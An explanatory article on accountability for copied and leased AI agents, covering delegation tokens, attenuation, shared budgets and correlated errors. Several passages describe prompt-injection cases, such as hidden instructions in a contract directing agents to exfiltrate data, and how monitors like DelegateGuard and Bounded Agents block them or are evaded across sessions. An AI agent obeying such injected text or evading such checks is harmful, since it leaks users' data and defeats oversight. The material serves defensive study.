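# Copied and leased AI agents: who answers for them, and how they can be audited and stopped

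## What is copied or leased when an AI agent is copied or leased?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task in several steps using a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. While a chatbot can answer a question about flights to Lisbon, an agent can search for the flights, compare the fares, fill in the passenger's details and pay. Because the agent is software, its owner can run many instances of it at once. Each instance, started from the same model, instructions and memory, is a copy. The owner can also lease copies, which means letting them work for someone else for a time, usually for a fee.

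Neither copying nor leasing an AI agent is technically hard, but both make it harder to establish who answers for a mistake. When a clerk in a travel agency books the wrong flight, the agency can normally find out which clerk made the booking and for which customer. If the booking was made by one of twenty identical copies of an AI agent, some of them working for other firms, the airline's records may not show which copy made it or for which customer.

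Take Ana, an imaginary travel booker who runs 20 copies of her agent. She keeps 12 for her own customers and leases 5 to company A and 3 to company B, which use them to arrange staff trips. The copies at A and B do not make reservations themselves. They send their orders to one shared booking subagent, S. (A subagent is an agent that another agent has started to do part of its task.)

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Ana is the principal of the 12 copies she keeps. The principal of the 5 copies hired by company A is less obvious, because A gives them their daily orders but Ana, as their owner, can still change them or shut them down.

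A delegation is a grant of limited authority, from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another. Ana might authorise a copy to book flights for up to €800 each, and the copy might then authorise S to book one particular seat. Ana's €800 limit reaches S only if the copy passes it on.

An access token is a string of characters that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. The agent's software attaches the token to each request, and the airline's server checks that the token is valid and that the request falls within the limits. With the simplest kind of token, the server checks nothing else, so anyone who has the string can use it, just as anyone carrying a hotel key card can open the door.

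### The parts of an agent

The developers' site AI Engineer points out that an agent's instructions, model, tool access and workspace are configured separately, and that giving the agent a specialist's name doesn't set up any of them. "Copying the agent" can therefore mean several things, depending on what happens to each part.

| Part | In Ana's case | When Ana starts another copy |
|---|---|---|
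| Model | The language model that chooses each next step | All copies normally call the same model on the servers of the provider, the company that supplies it |
| Instructions | Text such as "prefer direct flights, ask before spending over €800" | Each copy gets the same text |
| Memory | Saved notes on customers, and a working record of the current task | Each copy gets the saved notes or reads them from a common store; the working record starts empty |
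| Tools | Functions for flight search, email and payment | Each copy gets the same set unless Ana removes some |
| Credentials | The tokens, passwords and card details that open Ana's accounts | Each copy gets Ana's existing credentials, or a new set made out to that copy |

Copies begin to differ as soon as they start work. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) trace an agent's goals to its training, instructions, users' prompts and accumulated memories. Ana's copies start with all of these in common, but after a month, a copy at company A will have different prompts and memories from a copy at company B. This is one reason it is hard to say whether such copies are one agent or many.

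A new subagent tends to start with much of its parent's authority but little of its knowledge. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming system whose subagents work in isolated contexts, with their own prompts and limits on how long they may run. Early versions gave each subagent all of the main agent's tools, but the later design filters them, so that a subagent sent to explore the code gets tools for reading and none for writing. In other systems, inheritance is still the default. Under the rules printed in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation among agents, subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them, while every task description has to be self-contained. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the subagents in a large run follow the user's own permission rules, according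 to the company's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*.

Credentials matter most for accountability because they are the part that outsiders can check. Suppose all 20 copies share one token for Ana's airline account. A copy at company A books a seat, and the airline's server accepts the token and records a purchase by Ana's agency. A minute later, a copy at company B books another seat with the same token, and the server records another purchase by the agency. The airline's log doesn't show which copy made either purchase, or even whether it was one of the 12 that Ana kept. She may be able to find out from the copies' records, if they kept any and the hirers let her see them.

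All 20 copies share one token, so if Ana cancels it because a copy at B has misbehaved, she cuts off every copy. Until she cancels it, each leased copy can also reach her airline account for purposes unrelated to the lease.

Copying an agent's instructions does less damage than copying its token. Outsiders such as the airline tell agents apart by their tokens, so they can easily distinguish two copies with identical instructions but different tokens, but not two entirely different agents that share a token. Copying memory is more harmful than copying instructions, since a leased copy that still holds Ana's notes on her customers takes them to the hirer, but the notes can't be used to pay for a flight as the token can.

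Ana could instead give each copy its own credentials, but she would then have to issue and manage 20 sets. Some commercial services already separate the parts in roughly this way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Kimi发布托管智能体服务*, reported in November that the AI company Moonshot AI had begun to offer hosted agents, with eight ready-made templates for financial work. A firm copies a template into its own project space and connects its own research reports and private databases. The firm therefore receives a design and supplies the access itself.

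### Four arrangements

Ana's 12 copies are the simplest arrangement because they all have the same owner and the same principal. If one of them books the wrong flight, it may be hard to find out which one did it, but it was clearly working for Ana.

Leasing adds a second party, the hirer, to each copy. The 5 copies at A and the 3 at B run separately, each with its own working record, so A's travel plans can be kept out of B's records. How Ana and the hirer divide control is an open question. Ana wrote the instructions and perhaps supplied the credentials, while company A decides where its staff fly.

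S differs from a leased agent, though the two are easy to confuse. It is one running instance that takes orders from copies working for two companies, A and B. It may keep both sets of orders in the same memory and use the same token for both companies. If A and B both want the last seat on a plane, S is working for two principals with opposed interests. A copy that works only for A cannot have this conflict.

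Finally, subagents can start other subagents. S might start one for each airline it queries, and each of those might start another for seat selection. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct other agents, defines an agent swarm as a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, creates subagents while the task is running and gives them different roles, models, tools and contexts. Under this definition, the set of subagents is not fixed before the work begins, so an owner can know little about them beforehand, and a subagent need not be a copy of anything. By the third step, an agent that neither Ana nor company A chose, possibly running on another company's model, may be spending company A's money.

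Real deployments mix these arrangements, as Ana's does.

### Many agents for one owner

Running many agents for a single owner is common, and the numbers have grown quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* advertised up to 100 subagents for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The next version, in April, raised this to 300 subagents and about 4,000 steps per task, and the service now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, according to the company's page *Agent Swarm*. In one of Moonshot's examples, 300 subagents searched for the leading creators in 100 YouTube niches.

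Anthropic's documentation describes runs that use dozens to hundreds of agents. These totals cover the whole run, and fewer agents work at any one time. An online guide, Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, gives the limits as 16 at once and 1,000 in total. Even so, one person can start a large amount of work. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner used hundreds of agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Eleven days after the first change, the result came to roughly 750,000 lines of code. Google has a comparable feature in preview, *Swarm (/swarm)*, in which named agents coordinate on a shared message board while another agent checks their work.

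Research laboratories can run agents on models that the public cannot use. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on such a model had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Most of these agents are subagents with separate assignments, and the published figures do not show how many are exact copies. A specialised subagent that inherits its parent's permissions raises the same attribution problem as an exact copy, so the distinction matters less for accountability.

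Running more agents also costs more money. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that such systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes, not access tokens) as a single agent on an equivalent task, partly because each agent needs its own version of the same background. Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) argues that adding agents increases speed much more than the ability to solve harder problems. That limit would matter little to Ana, because twenty travellers who all want to fly on Friday present twenty easy problems.

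### Personal models and AI doubles

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) gives one reason someone might want many agents that resemble their owner, when many generic ones are already for sale. Branwen argues that a programmer who supervises 10 agents and reviews all their work can never keep pace with 10,000 agents that nobody reviews, so employers will have strong reason to remove the programmer from the process. On this view, a person stays useful only if the agents already know what that person would want and need to ask about little else.

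Branwen therefore proposes a model trained on one user's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it can predict what the user would write and choose. Current assistants mostly keep the model fixed and add a few notes about the user. The proposed system, which Branwen calls a guardian angel, would keep adjusting the model itself as it worked. It would estimate its own uncertainty, ask the user the hard questions and train on the answers, so that it need not ask the same question twice. The user would act as chief executive of an "AI corporation" with many agents under it. Branwen also expects this to improve security. A generic assistant will follow almost any text that reaches it, including a stranger's instruction hidden in an email, while a model with one person's settled preferences would have no reason to comply.

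Branwen calls the security benefit speculation, knows of no acceptable product of this kind, and has founded a start-up to build one. The first prototype was to be an imitation of Branwen, trained on about a gigabyte of Branwen's writing. The proposal gives a reason to build personal agents but no evidence yet that they work.

It would also change what a copy contains. If the personal part is in the model instead of in a separate file of notes, an owner cannot simply delete the private material before leasing out a copy. Copies that keep learning on different jobs would soon no longer share even the same model. An agent whose whole value lies in its attachment to one person is also poorly suited to leasing. Branwen's argument therefore supports a large private staff of agents, like Ana's 12, far more than her 8 leases.

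Simpler imitations of particular people are already in use. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, gave an agent his podcast interviews and public writing, along with internal messages, at first to help with drafting. He then opened it to the company's more than 1,000 employees, who can try out ideas on it before bringing them to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has an AI double that holds about 100 conversations a day.

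Allaire's double stands in for him, so the employees who consult it are not its principals. Most of the doubles in the newspaper's account give advice or appear on video, which requires the person's words and manner but very few of their credentials. A bad answer can mislead an employee, but it does not commit Circle to a purchase.

Doubles are also less widespread than the publicity around them suggests. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 23 managers and workers to invent stories about agents that imitate managers, because such agents are still speculative for most people at work. Some people also do not want to meet with a double. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him instead.

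### Leasing

Businesses routinely lease agents in a loose sense. A vendor builds an agent for a customer's task, runs it and charges by the month. One firm advertises this service under the title *Lease AI Agents. Don't Build Them*. Leanware advertises a similar one under the title *AI AGENT DEVELOPMENT COMPANY*, with a setup fee, a monthly fee and a list of named clients. This is ordinary subscription software. The agent has not worked for an earlier owner like Ana, so it comes with none of that owner's customers, habits or accounts.

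The closest real case to hers is that of Greg Buzek, who runs a research firm for the retail and hospitality industries. The Straits Times reports that since January 2026 he has sold access to a chatbot version of himself for US$30 a month. Subscribers pay to use the chatbot, but Buzek keeps ownership of it. It discusses his research with them but does not act on their behalf.

In Ana's sense of leasing, an owner hands a working agent to a hirer for a fixed period and then takes it back. For now, this is a product claim. HoodAgents, a blockchain marketplace, invites creators to package an agent once and list it for rent. In *Leasing and Delegation Capabilities*, Kodeus promises leases for set periods through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. The owner would keep title and take a share of the revenue. Kodeus' *Roadmap & Rollout Strategy*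 scheduled the first release and a trial marketplace for the last quarter of 2025. These vendor descriptions do not show that many people in Ana's position are leasing out their agents.

The design also covers only part of what Ana would need. A smart contract can end company A's access to her agent on the agreed day, but by itself it doesn't revoke the airline token the agent was carrying or cancel the orders the agent has already sent to S.

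## How does a copy prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

An airline that receives a booking request from one of Ana's copies has only the copy's credentials to go by. The easiest option is to give the copy Ana's username and password. This is impersonation, because the copy logs in as Ana and the airline's records show that Ana made every booking. Under delegation, the copy has its own identity, and the airline can see that Ana granted the authority and that the copy used it.

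Impersonation has spread because it is convenient. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. The post warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, especially in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, finds the same gap in logs, where services often record an agent's request exactly as they would record the user's own. Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest case because they click through the same pages as a person and bypass the controls that services place on programs.

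Suppose a customer complains about a €790 seat. If the copies log in as Ana, the airline can't tell from its records whether Ana, one of her copies, or a thief with her password bought it.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth 2.0 is a set of rules that lets a person give one online service access to an account at another without handing over a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) adds a way for a program to trade the tokens it has for a new one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it. For copy 7, one of the 12 that Ana keeps, an exchange could go as follows.

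1. Ana logs in at the airline's authorization server, the computer that issues tokens for the airline's services. She receives a token that identifies her and passes it to copy 7.
2. Copy 7 already has a token that identifies it as copy 7.
3. Copy 7 sends both tokens to the authorization server, Ana's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also states which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
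4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that copy 7 may act for Ana. Ana's token can include a field, "may_act", that identifies the party she allows to do so.
5. The server issues a new token, and copy 7 attaches it to the booking request.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Ana | The person whose authority the token carries |
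| act (actor) | Copy 7 | The agent using that authority |
| aud (audience) | The airline's booking service | Where the token works |
| scope | Book flights | What its holder may do there |
| exp (expiry) | 14:10 today | When it stops working |

If copy 7 leaves out its own token in step 3, the server can issue only an impersonation token, with Ana as the subject and no actor. Even when the server receives both tokens, its policy determines whether the new token names both Ana and the copy. A company can therefore use token exchange and still have logs that show only Ana.

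An impersonation token is still much safer than a password, since the server can limit it to one service, a few minutes or a single use. Requests for broad access weaken that protection. If a copy makes one request for permission to search and book at both an airline and a hotel, it is asking for all four combinations, even though it may only need to book the flight.

The standard also leaves each service to define what its scopes mean, so a "book flights" scope has no €800 limit unless the airline defines one. NIST points to a later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions.

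### Why identical copies need different keys

The "act" field identifies a copy only as precisely as the token that the copy presents for itself. If all 20 copies share that token, the server writes the same name into "act" every time, and the airline still can't tell which copy made a booking. Having each copy add its own number to its requests would not help, because copy 13 could send copy 7's number.

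A shared key also forces Ana to give every copy the same permissions, since the airline cannot set a lower limit for some copies if it cannot tell them apart. The key is also easier to steal, and NIST notes that people often leave agents' keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the key leaked at company A or B, whoever found it would have the same access as all 20 copies.

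One remedy is to tie each token to a secret key. Under a protocol called DPoP, the copy signs each request with its key, and the server rejects the token if the signature doesn't match. A thief who steals only the token can't use it. But if Ana duplicates the key along with the instructions and memory, all 20 copies can sign requests with it, so each copy has to get its own key after it starts.

Ana can automate this. South describes SPIFFE, an identity standard, and its companion software SPIRE, which issues each running program a short-lived identity and replaces it automatically. The software can confirm a program's identity only where it has information about the machines and control over them. It therefore suits the 12 copies on Ana's own servers better than the leased copies if those run on the hirers' machines, where she can't inspect what is running.

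### A credential that the user signs

With token exchange, the airline relies on an authorization server to confirm that Ana authorised copy 7. An earlier academic proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), added the user's own digital signature, which lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed a message and whether it has been changed since. The proposal uses three tokens.

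| Token | What it contains | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the person | The OpenID provider, the service where the person logs in, signs it |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities and limitations | The user registers the agent with the provider and controls its keys |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the permissions granted, and conditions such as an expiry time | The user signs it |

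The references can be hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a token's contents. If each copy has its own Agent-ID token, nobody can take the delegation Ana signed for copy 7 and attach it to copy 13.

When copy 7 presents these tokens, the airline can check with the provider that Ana's identity is valid and that the copy is registered. It can then check Ana's signature, the expiry time and whether the booking falls within the permissions. If everything matches, the airline knows that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for Ana and that she allowed this kind of action. All of this depends on the airline trusting the provider.

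The optional information about an agent's limitations can help a service decide when to involve a person. South and colleagues imagine a medical agent that can read only text but logs in with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The hospital's portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video, and the agent diagnoses the patient without using the video. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have asked a person to review the video.

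A valid signature doesn't show that Ana chose sensible permissions. A computer can enforce "may use the flight service but not the hotel service", but "book something reasonable" is too vague to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate plain instructions into precise rules, which the user then reviews. If the model makes a mistake and Ana misses it, she will have authorized the wrong rules with a valid signature.

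### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that each further delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. Suppose Ana authorises copy 13, which works for company A, to book European flights for A's staff at up to €800 each until Friday. Copy 13 then authorises the booking subagent S to buy one seat to Lisbon for at most €240 within the next hour. S can't authorise another subagent to spend €300 or to book a hotel, because S doesn't have that authority itself. If hidden text on a web page tricks S into trying to buy a €700 seat, the purchase fails, even though copy 13 could have made it.

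There are two main ways to narrow a token. With token exchange, an agent asks the authorization server for a weaker token for its subagent. This keeps control in one place, but every handover takes an extra request. South also describes macaroons and Biscuits, token formats that let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The token's signature covers each added restriction, so the next holder can't simply delete it. These formats are faster, but they make it harder to withdraw authority later. Neither method stops several copies from each spending up to the same limit.

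In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a program that enforces attenuation on every action an agent proposes. The program runs outside the language model, so text that misleads the model cannot change the rules. For each agent, it stores a grant that lists the agent's name, a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation it may create. The program also records whether the grant is still active.

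Write *P* for the purpose, *L* for the kinds of data, *O* for the operations, *D* for the destinations and *n* for the remaining levels. A parent agent can create a child only if

*P*(child) lies within *P*(parent),
*L*(child) ⊆ *L*(parent), *O*(child) ⊆ *O*(parent), *D*(child) ⊆ *D*(parent), and
*n*(child) < *n*(parent).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the child's list is also on the parent's. Because *n* falls at each step, the chain has to end.

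In the paper's main example, an agent has to summarise a confidential contract. It may read, transform and send the text, and it may delegate. It creates a formatting agent that may only transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a hidden malicious instruction for the agents to send its restrictive terms to an outside web address. The formatting agent might well try to obey, but the program blocks the message because the address is not on its list. The formatting agent can't create a helper with access to that address either.

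Tran-Truong and colleagues first ran 45 attacks and 45 legitimate actions through the program. It blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action, which mainly confirms that the code follows its rules. They then gave the attacks to two small language models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the program blocked them all. In longer conversations, where agents could revise a plan after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without the program and in 9 with it. All 45 ordinary tasks still finished. Stronger models might fall for fewer attacks, but the program would treat the same proposal the same way whichever model made it.

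All 9 leaks came from one kind of task, in which an agent reviewed code and posted a comment that outsiders could see. The program checks where data goes without reading it, so it must give the same answer to a harmless comment and to one containing a secret if the same agent sends both to the same place with the same declared purpose and kind of data. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this holds for any checker that ignores content. A filter that searched messages for secrets leaked nothing in a further test of 26 attacks, but it blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

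In that test, DelegateGuard let three attacks through, no fewer than a simple list of approved destinations did. But it blocked ten other cases that the list allowed, in which an agent either used authority the user had already withdrawn or sent the wrong data to an approved destination.

The results also depend heavily on the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The grants also have no field for money, so Ana would have to add one to enforce her €800 limit.

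### When the chain crosses companies

DelegateGuard works only if every action passes through it. One company can arrange that for its own agents. But suppose copy 13 runs at company A, S runs at a software firm, and S starts a seat-selection subagent at a third company. No single program handles the actions of all three agents, and the airline receives a request from a subagent it has never dealt with.

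Token exchange can record such a chain by placing one "act" field inside another. The outermost would identify the seat-selection subagent, the next S, and the innermost copy 13. However, under the standard, the receiving service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. If Ana asked the airline to refuse all bookings that began with copy 13, the airline could find the copy's name in the token but could not follow the standard and reject a booking because of it.

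The airline also has to trust whoever wrote that history. In the exchange Jones and colleagues describe, the authorization server adds the earlier actors to the new token, and the standard does not require copy 13 or S to sign their own steps. South argues that the final service should be able to verify the whole path back to the user, and that each step should narrow the permissions in a way others can check.

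According to South, existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls both the agents and the tools they use, but cooperation across organisations remains largely unsolved. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems for agents, but the interoperability of these systems is limited. There is no dependable way to cancel authority quickly along the whole chain. No popular protocol supports an agent that works for several people with different permissions. This affects every lease, because a leased copy has both an owner and a hirer, but the "sub" field holds only one subject.

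Publications from 2026 show the same gaps. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than current identity systems provide, and that those systems are still maturing. In April, McGuinness (2026) noted in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications still lacked a consistent way to describe the acting agent across token types. An airline can avoid the problem by dealing only with S's operator and holding that firm to a contract. It then knows whom to call about a bad booking, but it depends on the operator's records to learn that copy 13 ordered it.

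### Signed payment mandates

Payments need stronger evidence than most requests, because a customer may later dispute the charge. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which creates signed records called mandates. A customer who wants a direct flight to Lisbon on Friday for under €300 signs an Intent Mandate with that instruction. Once the agent finds a seat, the customer approves the purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the customer has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the seat meets the conditions exactly.

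Suppose one of Ana's customers disputes a booking that a copy made in this way. If the seat cost €320, the two mandates show that the copy broke the €300 limit. If it cost €280 but the flight left at five in the morning, they show that the copy kept to the written terms, but they can't show whether the customer would have accepted such an early flight.

South writes that the chain of mandates resolves the questions of authorization and authenticity. This is fair when the customer personally approves the seat, but too strong when the copy creates the Cart Mandate. The Cart Mandate then adds no new evidence of consent, so the evidence depends on how carefully the customer worded the first mandate.

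A valid signature also proves only that someone used the customer's key, and that person could be a thief with the customer's phone. The mandates don't show how well the copy searched. Hidden text on a travel site could steer it to a €280 seat when a suitable one cost €150, and both mandates would still be valid.

### The state of the standards

Token exchange is an established IETF standard, but much of the work on agents is newer. NIST's August post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry authorization details along a chain of people and agents. McGuinness's proposal for a consistent "act" field is an individual draft. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and the first version of this one reached its expiry date on 1 November 2026.

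NIST is still gathering opinions on agent identity and authorization. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, the NCCoE asks what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Ana faces the same decisions each time she starts a copy. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

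In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a second post on agent identity, followed in October. In November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which now uses "SI" for "super intelligence"), was still inviting comments, and the practical demonstration was still being planned.

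That demonstration should lead to a practical guide for agents in enterprises, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. NIST's August post describes consumer agents as a harder problem, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. An airline is in that position with all 20 of Ana's copies.

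## What goes wrong when many copies act at the same time?

With separate keys and narrow permissions, an airline can tell Ana's copies apart and hold each one to its own limits, but the copies can still do harm together. Twelve copies can overspend as a group while each obeys its limit. A flaw in their shared model affects all of them, including any copy Ana has assigned to check the others. One person with hundreds of copies can also take places that would otherwise have gone to others.

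### How twelve limits of $500 become $6,000

Suppose Ana has $2,000 to spend on hotel rooms for a conference. Twelve copies of her AI agent share the work, and she lets each spend up to $500 because some rooms cost more than others. Her credit card limit is far higher than $2,000, so the budget is only a number in a file that the copies can read. All 12 start at the same time.

1. Each copy reads the file and finds $2,000 remaining.
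2. Each chooses a room for $500, which is within its own limit and within the budget.
3. Each pays, then subtracts $500 from the figure in the file.

Ana has now spent $6,000, although every copy followed her rules. The figure was still correct when the copies read it but out of date by the time they paid. If each copy had read the figure and paid before the next one started, the first four would have spent the $2,000 and the fifth would have found nothing left. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because each copy's $500 limit is already lower than Ana's $2,000.

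Programmers call this a race condition. It can't happen when a single copy makes one booking at a time. The problem is much older than AI agents, and two employees can overdraw a company account in the same way.

The simplest remedy is to divide the money in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, when one agent hands work to another, it also hands over part of its budget, and the library deducts that amount from the first agent's limit. If Ana gave each of the twelve copies $166, they could never spend more than $1,992 in total. But then no copy could book a $500 room, even if the other eleven had spent nothing. An early version of Concordat also had a bug, fixed in the next version, that let an agent increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative amount.

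### Reserving the money first

Copies can keep within a shared budget if each has to reserve money before it pays. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a design, the Authority Protocol, in *Provable Authority*. They are executives of ChainIT, which is developing the protocol. Under the protocol, the copies send proposals to a control system that runs outside the language model, and they have no direct access to Ana's account.

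1. A copy proposes an exact payment, including the payee, amount and currency. The system computes a short fingerprint of these details.
2. The system checks that Ana has authorised this copy to make this kind of payment.
3. It reserves the amount against the shared budget. This step is atomic, which means that the system finishes checking and deducting for one request before it starts on the next.
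4. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. Software at the payment service recomputes the fingerprint from the instruction it has received. If the two match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

In one of the paper's examples, two requests for $4,000 each arrive together when $5,000 remains. The system reserves money for one and refuses the other. In Ana's case, four copies would get their $500, and the system would refuse the other eight before they paid for anything.

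This works only if the copies have no other way to pay, such as Ana's card number. A copy that crashes after making a reservation ties up the money until the reservation expires or someone cancels it. If a payment request gets no reply, the money may or may not have gone, and the protocol requires the system to check before trying again. The paper reports no tests. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that existing payment networks don't generally accept credentials like theirs, so each network would need its own checkpoint.

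With the one-use credential in step 4, if a copy misses a confirmation and sends the same payment again, the payment service rejects the repeat. Not every payment design has guaranteed this. Google's signed payment mandates had expiry times, but according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), the specification did not require services to refuse a second use before the expiry. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of the same protocol, listed single use among the properties that services must enforce. Even with this protection, twelve one-use authorisations for $500 each add up to $6,000, so Ana would also need the reservation.

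### Combinations that no single check catches

Money is easy to add up, but some limits concern combinations of actions. Ana's copies need to read customers' passport details and send emails to hotels. She doesn't want one copy to read a passport and another to email its contents to a stranger, but a program that checked each action separately would allow both. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which deals with safety rules for fleets of different agents, describes this pattern, in which one agent reads from a sensitive source and a later one writes related information somewhere else, such as a contact's phone number into calendar notes.

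*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that a program outside the language model record the kinds of action the agents take during a session and block any request that would complete a combination on a forbidden list. If the list pairs "read a confidential file" with "send a message outside", the program blocks whichever comes second. The list can also contain longer sequences, because an attacker might read a file, copy it into a shared folder and then send the copy.

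Muruaga proves that no forbidden outcome can occur if the list covers every dangerous combination and stays fixed during the session, and if the program handles requests one at a time. The last condition serves the same purpose as the atomic reservation. Without it, if one copy asked to read and another asked to send at the same instant, each check might find an empty history and allow the request.

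The program's protection depends heavily on the list. The program blocked all 544 simulated attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of attempts succeeded. The program also interfered with ordinary work. In separate tests with a Claude model, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest settings, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

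For Ana, the main weakness is that the program keeps a separate history for each session, so if her 12 copies run in 12 sessions, they have 12 histories. Muruaga tried an attack that split the forbidden actions between two sessions, and it worked, as the paper says it would. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) partly fixes this. In that design, subagents inherit the history, and an agent can't clear it by asking for a new session, because a session begins only when an owner starts a task. But if Ana herself starts a copy for a new task, it still begins with an empty history.

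She could put all 12 copies in one session. Then a passport that copy 3 read at nine might stop copy 8 from emailing a hotel about a different customer at noon. The more copies share a history, the more legitimate work it is likely to block. A program that tracked the passport details themselves would avoid this, but it would have to recognise them even after a copy had reworded or summarised them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), lists concurrent work and delayed effects as one of three fundamental challenges in controlling what agents may do.

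### Why a second copy is a weak check on the first

Ana might ask copy 2 to check copy 1's bookings. Suppose copy 1 gets 100 of 1,000 bookings wrong. If copy 2 also fails 10% of the time, and its failures are independent of copy 1's, it will miss about 10 of those 100 errors.

The general rule is

chance that an error survives = *p* × *q*,

where *p* is the chance that copy 1 makes a mistake and *q* is the chance that copy 2 fails on a booking that copy 1 has already got wrong. In the example both are 10%, which leaves 1% of all bookings wrong. But copy 2 has the same model and instructions as copy 1, so whatever misled copy 1 will probably mislead copy 2 as well, and *q* will be much higher than 10%.

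In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured something close to *q* for six small models that answer questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly, they had it answer the same question again without seeing its first attempt. In 79% of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. At that rate, 79 of Ana's 100 wrong bookings would pass the check. Reading a scan is harder for a small model than reading a hotel confirmation is for a current one, so her figure might be much lower. It would have to fall to 10% for the check to work as well as an independent one.

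Showing the model its earlier answer did not solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues asked the models to judge their own answers, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues similarly that a model reviewing or testing code tends to overlook the same security flaws it tends to write.

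Shared flaws also make losses more likely to occur together. Suppose each of the 12 copies has a 5% chance of misreading an airline's new refund rules. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 12 misread the rules is practically zero. If the cause lies in the model or in Ana's instructions, the chance is close to 5%. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second they come all at once, and an insurer has to decide whether Ana has had one accident or twelve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves more generally that adding agents to a fleet that runs on one model averages out their independent mistakes but does not reduce the risk from the shared model.

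### How many opinions twelve copies are worth

Instead of one checker, Ana could ask all 12 copies the same question and take the average or the majority answer. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent answers this is worth:

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

*N* is the number of answers, and *ρ* measures how strongly their errors are correlated. Twelve answers count as twelve independent answers when *ρ* is 0, but as only one when *ρ* is 1.

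Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026). Kohli tested nine larger models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026). The first two rows below come from the estimation questions and the third from the sentence judgements.

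| Who answers | Number of answers | *ρ* | Worth this many independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, run repeatedly | 30 | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | 30 | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Judges from seven model families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 |

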